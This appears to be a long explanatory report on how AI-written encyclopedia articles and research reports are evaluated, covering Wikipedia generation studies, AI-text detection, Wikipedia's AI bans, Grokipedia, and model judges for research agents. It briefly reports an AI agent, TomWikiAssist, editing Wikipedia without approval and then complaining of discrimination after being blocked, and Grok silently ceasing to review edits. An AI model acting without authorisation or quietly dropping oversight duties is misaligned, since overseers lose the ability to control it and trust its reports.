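Some faults may take longer than eleven months to appear. The program's article on 3-M syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, went up on 26 June 2008. According to its diagnosis section, no laboratory in a certain directory offered prenatal genetic testing for the syndrome. That could become false as soon as one laboratory joined the directory. The program also copied its passages, and editors may not notice copied wording for years. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can follow such sentences for much longer than Sauper and Barzilay did.

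### WikiKreator and WikiWrite

Banerjee and Mitra had less success with WikiKreator, which joined parts of different sentences. Editors removed some of its text as incoherent and reported copyright violations where it kept long runs of words from its sources. The researchers then compared WikiKreator with WikiWrite, which also paraphrases, by adding text from each program to 40 randomly chosen stubs.

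| Result | WikiKreator | WikiWrite |
|---|---|---|
| Whole addition kept | 15 | 32 |
| Addition modified | 5 | 5 |
| Addition removed | 20 | 3 |
| Average change in size | 287 bytes | 424 bytes |
| Average number of edits | 3.82 | 1.39 |

The difference in removals is far too large to be due to chance. Banerjee and Mitra credited paraphrasing, which probably helped with copyright. But WikiWrite also had a stricter way of joining sentences and a method of ordering them, so the test can't show how much each change contributed.

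The researchers also used WikiWrite to create 50 Wikipedia articles on subjects that had none. By 25 January 2016, 47 were in the main part of Wikipedia, and editors had removed the other three as promotional. The claim that Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the articles is based on this count. With a sample of 50, the true rate at which Wikipedia keeps such articles could be from about 83% to 99%.

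An article counted as kept even if editors had rewritten much of it. Only 12 of the 50 still had all their original text. The surviving articles had kept 72% of their references and averaged 11 edits each, some of which were the researchers' own repairs to faulty page formatting. The article on the racing driver Dick Barbour needed one minor change, while editors extensively rewrote the one on Atripliceae, a group of plants. Reviewers complained about the language and tone of some articles, such as the one on the talonid, part of a molar tooth.

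New drafts often wait weeks for a volunteer to review them before they join the main encyclopedia. If a reviewer approved these articles, their survival is stronger evidence of quality than if they had been published without review. But a reviewer can approve a draft without checking each sentence against its source.

### What retention measures

Suppose one program posts 100 articles, and editors read all of them and remove five. Another program posts 100 articles, and editors read only ten but again remove five. Both programs have a retention rate of 95%, yet half of the second program's articles failed when somebody read them. In general,

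retention = 1 − (share of articles that editors read × share of those that they remove)

A researcher who reports only how many generated articles survive can't tell good articles from neglected ones. Lsjbot's articles on Cebuano Wikipedia are an extreme case, since millions of them survive with hardly anyone to check them.

Retention also depends on when researchers count the surviving articles. Editors kept the bot-written articles on Volapük Wikipedia in 2007 but later deleted most of them, so a study that ended that year would have reported high retention. Averaging over articles of different ages hides such changes, and neither pair of researchers reported how many articles survived to a fixed age, such as six months after posting.

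A fair test would also include new human-written articles on similar subjects. If editors keep 94% of those as well, WikiWrite's rate is ordinary. Page views would help show which articles had readers, and counting surviving sentences would show whether editors left an article alone or replaced its text. Even then, retention would measure only whether the text was acceptable to the people who saw it, and they can miss factual errors, as the Marrakesh editor did.

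### Tests on people who hadn't agreed to them

Neither Sauper and Barzilay nor Banerjee and Mitra report asking Wikipedia's editors for permission or telling them that a program had written the text. This is open to objection because the editors had volunteered to build an encyclopedia, and the researchers used their time to grade software. In the WikiKreator experiment alone, the stubs that received generated text had about 150 edits. Readers took a greater risk, since some articles gave medical information. A patient who found a misplaced passage like the program's on treating macular hole would have had no warning.

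Researchers have a scientific reason not to tell editors that a machine wrote an article. Editors who know may check it more strictly than usual or delete it on principle, and the test then measures their attitudes to machines. The researchers could also argue that anyone may edit Wikipedia, that their topics needed articles, and that editors could undo any change.

As precautions, Sauper and Barzilay added citations and posted nothing from their simpler programs. They thought it improper to publish articles from systems that had already done badly, especially about diseases. Because they withheld those articles, they lacked the comparison that would have made their results informative, and they called the results an additional observation and not a rigorous study.

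Banerjee and Mitra likewise posted complete articles only from WikiWrite. They compared it with WikiKreator on stubs, which they thought was safer because, they said, editors constantly monitor stubs. Editors did remove half of WikiKreator's additions, but readers could see the faulty text until then. If fewer editors watched the stubs than the researchers assumed, the test was both less safe and less informative.

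Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recruiting editors to judge drafts outside the live encyclopedia, as Shao and colleagues did with STORM. However, this method doesn't show how editors treat articles they haven't been asked to review.

### How many new articles are AI-generated

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone could generate and publish articles as these researchers had, and many people did so without planning to study the results. Brooks and colleagues at Princeton University ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, and estimated that 4.36% contained significant AI-generated content. They had set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before March 2022, when almost no AI text can have been present.

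Bayer, in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, doubts that the detectors made as few mistakes on the new articles as on the old ones. The old articles had been through years of editing, and the researchers had extracted their text differently, which can affect a detector. The two detectors also often disagreed.

Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the answer. If a detector catches a share *d* of AI-generated articles and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share *t* satisfies

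share flagged = *d* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose it flags 5% of new articles:

| AI articles caught (*d*) | Human articles wrongly flagged (*f*) | True share of AI articles (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 8.2% |

Many generated articles may well go undetected. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on the kinds of text editors actually produce with language models, such as a continued paragraph or a sentence reworded to be neutral. Earlier tests had mostly used whole articles written from a one-line request. Accuracy on the realistic text was lower by up to 10% for detectors trained on such data, 20% for ready-made ones, and 32% for methods that need no training. Detectors trained only on the simpler AI text had learned its superficial features and did badly on other kinds. The researchers concluded that most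 detectors are too unreliable for automatic use on Wikipedia. They tested models from 2025 and earlier and no commercial detectors, so current accuracy could be better or worse.

Brooks and colleagues also looked at the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted organisations such as small businesses and restaurants, and another eight pushed a view on a divisive political subject. One editor had written five flagged articles about disputed moments in Albanian history. Three were translations. Others were well organised and had good citations, apparently because people who knew the subject had used a model to help them write. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from editors or bots. But Bayer points out that the study doesn't report how many AI-generated articles survived, so it can't show whether Wikipedia's ordinary checks were enough.

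### From quick deletion to a ban

English Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules in three steps. In August 2025 they let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, which can take a week. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, editors needed to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for AI-generated text, explains that the rule, known as G15, covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that nobody seems to have reviewed properly. Typical signs are invented references and leftover remarks to the user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article".

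On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles. According to Adair, many editors saw it as a placeholder.

The third step came on 20 March 2026, when Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models began to prohibit using them to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of these after checking them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. Quartz reports that they must know the source language well enough to check the translation. The vote was 40 to 2, but the voters were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of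 thousands of people who edit Wikipedia each year.

German Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May with a ban and exceptions much like the English ones.

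### How editors enforce the rules

Editors can't enforce the ban by running every article through a detector. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and it requires more evidence than style before anyone is punished. A high detector score is also not a valid reason for speedy deletion, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the volunteers' work.

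The volunteers therefore use odd phrasing and formatting only to decide where to look. They then open the sources, check who added the text, and read that person's other recent contributions. This takes time. For example, an AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French documents, but they had little to do with the passage, and the French one was about a different animal. Someone who checked only that the sources existed would have accepted the passage. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, says it still makes mistakes.

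Software catches some cases earlier. Since December 2025 an automatic filter has logged edits that look AI-generated, and since September 2026 another has checked for citations that seem to come from a chatbot. The editing page also warns people who paste text that still contains hidden data from a major chatbot.

For people who have added a lot of AI text, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a whole series of contributions without reviewing each one. This is allowed only if the person

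- has been blocked for using AI,
- is no longer active,
- admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up, or
- is the subject of an agreement among editors on a noticeboard.

Before a contributor's text can be removed, it must match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely AI-generated, and a contributor who has been blocked must have had time to appeal. If the contributor is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose it for deletion. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case and deletes the article unless somebody has objected. Anyone can restore removed text after checking all of it against its sources.

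This requires whoever wants to keep a passage to show that it is sound. Normally, whoever objects to it has to find the fault, which can take far longer than generating the passage did. However, some accurate text will disappear because nobody has time to check it.

The rules also apply to programs that act on their own. According to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without approval, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI.

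A ban on AI writing doesn't keep AI-written sources out of Wikipedia. *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (LaLIST, November 2026) reported that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that rely heavily on AI-generated text. The French news outlet Next had identified about 20,000 such sites. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) announced that Next and Wikimedia France, the French association that supports Wikipedia, are building a tool to help editors deal with these sites. A human editor who carefully paraphrases one of them follows the ban but may still add false AI-generated claims to Wikipedia.

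### The arguments over the ban

The ban's supporters mainly argue that AI text often breaks Wikipedia's content rules and that volunteers can't check it as fast as it arrives. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said reports about language models were overwhelming people. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged that newer models invent less. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he still called the problem "very, very bad" and said Wikipedia didn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly.

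Supporters also want to preserve what IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) calls a "purely human-written corpus". Quaremba and colleagues warn that language models, which learn partly from Wikipedia, may get worse if they train on too much unfiltered machine text.

However, some experienced editors have worried since 2023 that Wikipedia resists change by reflex. Wikipedia is short of labour, and the ban applies to good text as well as bad. It would cover WikiCrow's statements about genes, which had better citation support in 2024 than Wikipedia's own, and the well-sourced articles that Brooks and colleagues found knowledgeable people writing with a model's help. The ban is also hard to enforce against anyone who edits the output carefully, so it may mostly stop careless users and honest ones.

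The last point is a weaker argument against the ban than it seems, because people who post AI text don't usually check it, and these careless users cause most of the work. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in the first half of 2025, staff at Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, found more and more text with signs of AI use in their programmes. By January 2026 the organisation was telling people not to paste AI output into Wikipedia, because the cited sources often didn't support it.

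The two sides disagree less about other uses of AI. The ban covers writing, so editors may still use a model to look for sources or for gaps in an article. Wales thinks AI agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss on obscure subjects. As of December 2026, English Wikipedia's ban and its two exceptions remain in force.

### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by its language model, Grok. Musk considered Wikipedia too left-wing. He said that programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as the licence permits, and added material from elsewhere on the web. By August 2026 Grokipedia's stated total was more than six million articles.

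*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's text and citations with Wikipedia's, using a copy of 99.8% of the site downloaded within three days of its launch. The paper cites an earlier review by Taha Yasseri of the 1,800 most-edited Wikipedia articles that had a counterpart on Grokipedia. Yasseri found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia, but with more emphasis on fluent narrative and less on attribution. Spot checks by journalists suggested that it added opinions close to Musk's own. Later comparisons have mostly been unfavourable. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, refers to investigations that found conspiracy theories, low-credibility sources and, in some articles, a slant to the right.

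So much of the text comes from Wikipedia that the site's average accuracy is a poor measure of Grok's writing, since a copied article is about as accurate as the original. Auditors learn more from the passages that Grok added or changed, such as those that PolitiFact criticised.

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia but can't edit it themselves. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, described in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok had come to propose most of the changes as well as approve them. In the first months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes.

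Grok then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a simple update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but it also went unanswered. They then collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and found no decision dated after late April, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Spam doesn't explain the halt, because 97% of the suggestions were labelled as factual updates and Grok had previously accepted about three-quarters of these.

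To check whether the articles were changing in some other way, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. None of the main text had changed. If the pages were a random sample, the calculation used for Sauper and Barzilay's articles would put the share of changed pages below 1%. The sample probably wasn't random, since web archives tend to save popular pages more often, but one would also expect popular pages to be updated more often.

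The public record of edits was also unreliable. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the site then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. In the log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted changes now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. Using this log to measure how often Grok accepts corrections would therefore give the wrong result.

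Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. For five months, however, every sentence on the site had survived because nobody outside xAI could remove one. The errors could also spread when AI systems cited the site. DiResta and Robertson point to a March 2026 count of roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT and other AI systems, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

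### Adair's check of his own entry

Grokipedia has two articles about Adair, a journalism professor at Duke University and the founder of PolitiFact. One confuses him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. It describes 19 years in minor league baseball and then Adair's real career in journalism.

The other article is about the right man, and he compared it with Wikipedia's:

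| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,600 words | 700 words |
| Errors he found | 32 | 0 |

Grokipedia's article, which is labeled as fact-checked by Grok, has one error for every 175 words. At that rate, an article as short as Wikipedia's would have about four errors, so length alone doesn't explain the difference in errors. Much of the extra length is repetition. The article explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives Adair's academic title four times.

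Adair classified only seven of the 32 errors as made-up facts, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never received. A check for made-up facts alone would have missed most of the errors.

He also liked that Grok had turned up details from obscure parts of the web, and he thinks it can add context and balance that Wikipedia often lacks. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors, but it dwelt on minor events, gave too little weight to bigger ones and included no criticism of his work. He would give Grok's writing a D, but he concludes that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI for research.

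This is one person's count for one article, and PolitiFact had already criticised Grokipedia. But Adair could recognise errors about his own life that an outside checker might never find, including some that no published source would contradict. He could also see what was missing from the accurate article, which would have got a perfect score if judged only on errors.

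## Applying the lessons to other long AI-written texts

A Wikipedia article has a familiar form and detailed rules, and often there is a human-written version to compare it with. A research report, literature review or briefing may have none of these. Suppose the harbour board in the invented Corran Point example asks a research agent whether to reopen the lighthouse as a museum. There is no reference answer to compare the report with, and two competent analysts could reach opposite conclusions. The board wants a recommendation, which Wikipedia's ban on original research would rule out. It also needs to know what the repairs will cost, so a well-sourced history of the lighthouse could make a good encyclopedia article and still be useless to the board.

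Two good reports on the same question may have little in common. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both address the question, so neither would be a fair reference for judging the other.

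### Benchmarks for research agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. When there are no reference articles, its makers have to create another standard, and they have tried several since 2025.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, sorted 44,019 research requests from users of a chatbot by topic, then had specialists write 100 tasks with a similar mix. A model judge draws up criteria for each task and marks two reports against them, the new one and a reference report by Google's research agent. If the weighted marks are *S* for the new report and *R* for the reference, the final score is

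*S* ÷ (*S* + *R*)

A score of 50% therefore means that a report did as well as the reference. The formula also narrows the gaps between scores, since a report with a mark of 6 against the reference's 8 still gets 43%. In the June 2025 results, Google's agent led with 48.9% and OpenAI's had 47.0%. This lead is weak evidence that Google's agent was better, because the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an agent running on that model had written both the reference reports and the winning ones.

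Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write all 2,593 criteria for the 101 tasks in *ResearchRubrics*. The writers had scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each one. *Wiki Live Challenge* and Huang and colleagues' benchmark use Wikipedia as the standard.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge reports written for 40 tasks from earlier benchmarks. It scored each report alone on whether it did what the task asked, and compared reports in pairs on reasoning and readability.

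| Benchmark by | Published | Standard of comparison | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | June 2025 | Model-written criteria and a reference report | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, 48.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | November 2025 | Human-written criteria | Gemini Deep Research, 67.7% |
| *Wiki Live Challenge* | February 2026 | Reviewed Wikipedia articles | Gemini 3 Pro agent, 58% of writing comparisons |
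| Huang and colleagues | October 2026 | 44,102 links between subjects | Claude Opus 5, 57.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | November 2026 | Human-reviewed criteria and rival reports | ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, 83.1 out of 100 |

The scores can't be used to measure progress from one year to the next, because each benchmark has its own scale. The ranking of the systems also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 led Huang and colleagues' table by six points but came fourth of nine in Wu and colleagues', 16 points behind the leader. Huang and colleagues scored only coverage and ran the model with ordinary web search. Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's research product and gave a fifth of the marks for readability, on which Claude's reports scored 45 out of 100.

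Some benchmark makers also have a stake in the result. Several of Wu's colleagues worked on LongCat, the Chinese company Meituan's research agent, which came second with 82.6. *DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from real requests to Perplexity's research agent and ranks that agent first in every subject area. These results may be right, but results from a neutral tester would carry more weight.

### Scoring with a rubric

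A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Sharma and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. One person writes a task and 20 to 43 criteria for it. A second person reviews them, and a third makes the final changes.
2. Each criterion gets a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something essential, and negative weights are for faults.
3. A model judge reads the report and decides whether it satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
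4. A program multiplies each weight *w* by the verdict *m*, adds up the results and divides by the total of the positive weights:

score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* ÷ Σ (positive *wᵢ*)

For the harbour board's report, a very short rubric might give these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the cost of repairs | 5 | Fully | 5 |
| Explains the heritage rules | 4 | Not at all | 0 |
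| Compares similar museums | 3 | Partly | 1.5 |
| Names the wrong owner | −4 | Fully | −4 |

The total is 2.5 points out of 12, or 21%. Without the mistake about the owner, it would be 54%. On a longer rubric, several optional points could make up for a missing essential one, so the board should see the scores on the essential criteria as well as the total.

The wording of the criteria and the answers allowed affect how well the judge agrees with people. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with an F score, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 when the judge could only answer yes or no, and 0.53 to 0.57 when it could also answer "partly", though matching three categories is harder than matching two. Short examples in the criteria raised agreement by up to 0.04. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell by about 0.2.

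More detailed criteria don't necessarily make model judges agree more. *DEER* (2025) measured agreement among five model judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.46 with a simple prompt, 0.33 with many narrow criteria, and 0.55 when the judges also had experts' notes on what to look for in each subject.

Judges also struggle to score a report meaningfully without another to compare it with. Du and colleagues noticed that models scoring reports alone gave nearly all of them high marks, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) reports many ties and reversed rankings between reports that clearly differed in quality. Wu and colleagues tested this by revising 40 reports, making one version of each better, one worse and one different but equally good. Their method, which compares reports in pairs, recognised 80% of the improvements and 48% of the deteriorations. When the judge scored each report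 alone on the same criteria, it recognised 15% and 35%. The researchers chose the cut-off for a tie using these same reports, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

### How well judges agree with experts

Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its decisions with people's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports that answered computer science questions. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three model judges with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience.

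| Study | Decision | Judge agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Better of two reports | 71% | 68% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Better of two reports, or a tie | 52% | 55% |
| Wu and colleagues | Better of two reports, or a tie | 86% | – |
| *Wiki Live Challenge* | Better of two articles on one criterion | 84% | – |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Whether a report meets a criterion | 85% | 81% |

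Judges thus match people about as often as people match each other, but this is less reassuring when people agree only 55% of the time. That figure is low partly because a tie against a win counted as a disagreement. With half credit for such cases, the experts' agreement was 83%. Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues found it was much higher for one strong, one middling and one weak system than for several of similar quality.

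A judge can rank systems fairly well over many reports and still be unreliable on a single one. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. The correlation for whole systems rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out one system, whose reports they had reformatted. They recommend using overall preferences only to validate rankings of systems. The judge's score is therefore less useful to a harbour board assessing one report than to someone comparing systems over many reports.

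The same study suggests that judges resemble well-informed researchers more than specialists. The judge agreed with the experts on 65% of comparisons when the questions were near the experts' field, but on 57% when the experts had written the questions about their own research topics. These figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so chance could explain the gap.

Scores also vary when the report stays the same. *RubricAtlas* (2026) reran its judge on 100 reports and estimated the random error in one report's score at 4.1 points, part of which came from small changes in the wording of the criteria. If the errors in two scores are independent, the error in the difference between them is 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points. Two reports' scores therefore have to differ by about 11 points before random error becomes an unlikely explanation.

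High agreement between a judge and people may only mean that the test was easy. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read a judge's scores along with its reasons, and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. Accepting a score after reading the reasons for it is much easier than reaching the same score independently. Wu and colleagues' judge had 86% agreement with people overall, but only 59% on which report had better evidence. It also identified none of the seven pairs that people had called a tie.

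### Length, confidence and family resemblance

Longer reports tend to score higher. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. The higher scores may be deserved, since a longer report can satisfy more criteria. Testing whether padding alone raises scores would require lengthening reports without adding content and scoring them again. *DeepResearch RewardBench* does attribute 7.7% of judge errors to mistaking length, headings and formatting for substance.

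Confident prose can mislead a judge in a similar way. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which reviews the known biases, warns that judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. Labels alone can also mislead a judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. The judge should therefore not see a report's title page.

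Judges also favour text by their own model family. To measure this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older families of open models judge one another's answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own family would be misleading, because a strong family deserves to win often. The researchers instead kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge:

family preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

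Judges from all four model families gave their own family's answers more support than the other judges did, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Qwen's answers, for example, got 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others.

Precise criteria don't remove a judge model's bias toward its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. Among outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own and how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If a judge passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. GPT-5's ratio was 20 on programming tests, but its verdicts there were 97% accurate, so the ratio compares rare errors. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria,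 the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers, probably because the writing itself is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the words of answers from their own model family more easily, and that allowing for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged lists of story requirements that models had picked from a common pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. The preference for their own work disappeared, but it came back when the researchers labelled a list as the judge's own, whichever model had picked it. Hiding names is therefore still worthwhile, but a judge from a different family is a better safeguard.

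A panel of judges from several companies also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. However, agreement among three judges counts for somewhat less than three independent opinions, because models can share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

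The effect of presentation order is easier to deal with. When the two answers swapped places, Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases, and Wu and colleagues' much newer judge did in 6%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and either count a reversal as a tie or average the two verdicts.

The choice of judge can still change the result. On 20 of their tasks, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's ranking of the systems with those of two other judges. DeepSeek's model ranked them in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with GPT-5.5's. The top-ranked system and the main judge were also both from OpenAI, so the system's half-point lead over LongCat is weak evidence that it is better.

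### Which lessons carry over

Work on generating text from infoboxes and Wikidata showed that a text should claim only what its evidence supports. Networks learned to invent facts because the human-written sentences they were trained on contained facts missing from the records. A research agent may likewise invent facts if a client demands a firm answer and the evidence is thin. The same lesson applies to reports, but the rule has to be looser than Wikipedia's because a report is supposed to draw conclusions. A fact needs a source, a calculation needs its inputs, and a recommendation needs an argument that readers can follow. A judge that requires a source for every sentence would mark a report down for including the analysis the client paid for.

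Leakage is still a problem, but the marking scheme leaks more often than a reference article does. Sharma and colleagues published all their tasks and criteria, so an agent with web search could find them. A report for a private client is safer, as long as the agent never sees the marking criteria. For a literature review, the agent may also find an existing review of the subject and paraphrase it, and the result could pass every factual check without containing any new research.

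Any long text needs separate scores for truth and coverage. If the list of what it should cover comes from Wikipedia, as in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, a report gets no credit for important facts that Wikipedia lacks. Judges can miss omissions even when they have such a list. *RubricAtlas* describes a test in which researchers deleted the passages relevant to 27 questions. One judge lowered its score on 20 of the questions and another on 22.

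Citation checks also apply to other long AI-written texts, but with two complications. First, reports often rely on paid databases or a client's own documents, which an outside checker can't open. Second, a citation check tests only whether the source supports the claim. On a disputed question, a page may fully support a claim that most other research contradicts, so somebody also has to search for evidence against the main conclusions. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, the cited pages supported at most 68% of the cited statements for any agent, but they directly contradicted only 3% to 7%. Most of the failures were therefore statements that the cited page didn't establish, in some cases because the page was inaccessible.

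Choosing raters who can see the fault is even more important for these texts than for encyclopedia articles. A Wikipedia editor can recognise promotional language on any subject, but only a building conservator is likely to notice that a repair estimate leaves out the lantern room. Harbour board members can judge whether the report answers their question, but they commissioned it because they can't tell what the right estimate is.

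Finally, a report's survival is even weaker evidence of its quality than a Wikipedia article's. Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article, and the site records who did. A briefing may have three readers and no record of corrections, so a year without complaints could mean that it is accurate or just that nobody read it.

### What a count of claims misses

Suppose the second section of the harbour board's report puts the cost of repairs at £400,000, citing a 2026 survey. The sixth section uses a repair cost of £250,000, from a 2019 survey, to calculate that the museum would break even after eight years. Both figures match their sources, so a checker that examines each claim separately would pass them, even though the report's recommendation is wrong because it relies on the older figure. A simple precaution is to list every important number, date and name with the sections where it appears, and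 look for mismatches.

*ReportLogic* (2026) examined reports that kept losing comparisons of their logic and found three recurring faults. Some reports made claims that were individually plausible but couldn't all be true. Others used smooth transitions that suggested an argument where there was none. Others asserted causes without explaining how they worked. For example, "Visitor numbers at coastal museums have risen, so Corran Point will cover its costs" gives no reason to expect that the new visitors will come to Corran Point or spend enough there.

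Model judges don't reliably notice such gaps. *ReportLogic* tested judges on text with deliberate logical defects, and OpenAI's o3 was especially likely to overlook missing reasons and weak links between sentences. The researchers suspect that a model trained to reason fills in the missing steps itself.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a similar test on ten questions. The researchers wrote two equally fluent versions of each report, one sound and one with circular arguments or unsupported claims. Du and colleagues' scoring method rated the flawed versions only about 9% lower on average, and rated several of them higher than the sound ones. A new measure designed to test reasoning rated the flawed versions 40% lower. The gap between the two methods is partly due to Du and colleagues' formula, which shrinks differences. If a report is as good as its reference and its raw mark then falls by 40%, its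 final score falls by only 25%. But the formula can't explain why some flawed reports scored higher than sound ones.

Counting correct claims also doesn't show whether a report gives each subject the right amount of space. The harbour board's report could give four pages to the lighthouse keepers and one sentence to asbestos in the tower, with every claim correct. Repetition can even raise a precision score if the report states the same true fact in five sections and the program counts it five times. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark addresses a related fault by measuring the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. They added this measure after noticing that research agents strayed from the subject more often than they invented things outright. But judges and experts often disagreed about which paragraphs were relevant, so a person still has to read the whole report.

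### Checking a 5,000-word report

Suppose the harbour board's report has 5,000 words and makes 200 factual claims. If 95% are true, 10 are false, or one every 500 words on average. A board member who repeats five claims at random has a 23% chance of repeating at least one false one. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on which claims are false. One wrong repair estimate could cost the board a great deal of money, while ten wrong dates in the history section would be embarrassing.

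A sensible check has five steps.

1. **Write the coverage list first.** Before the agent starts, someone who understands the decision lists what the report must contain, perhaps 20 points with eight marked as essential. If they wait until they have read the report, they will tend to list what it happens to cover.

2. **Choose the claims to check.** Number the claims and draw a random sample. Separately, mark every claim that the recommendation depends on and check all of these. They shouldn't count towards the percentage unless they are also in the random sample, because important claims may be more or less accurate than the rest.

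   For a sample of *n* claims out of *N*, of which a share *p* is true, the 95% margin of error is roughly

   1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

   The second fraction shrinks the margin as the sample approaches the whole report. With 200 claims, ten of them false:

   | Claims checked | Margin of error | Chance of finding none of the ten |
   |---|---|---|
   | 25 | ±8.0 points | 25% |
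   | 50 | ±5.2 points | 5% |
   | 100 | ±3.0 points | under 0.1% |
   | 200 | none | none |

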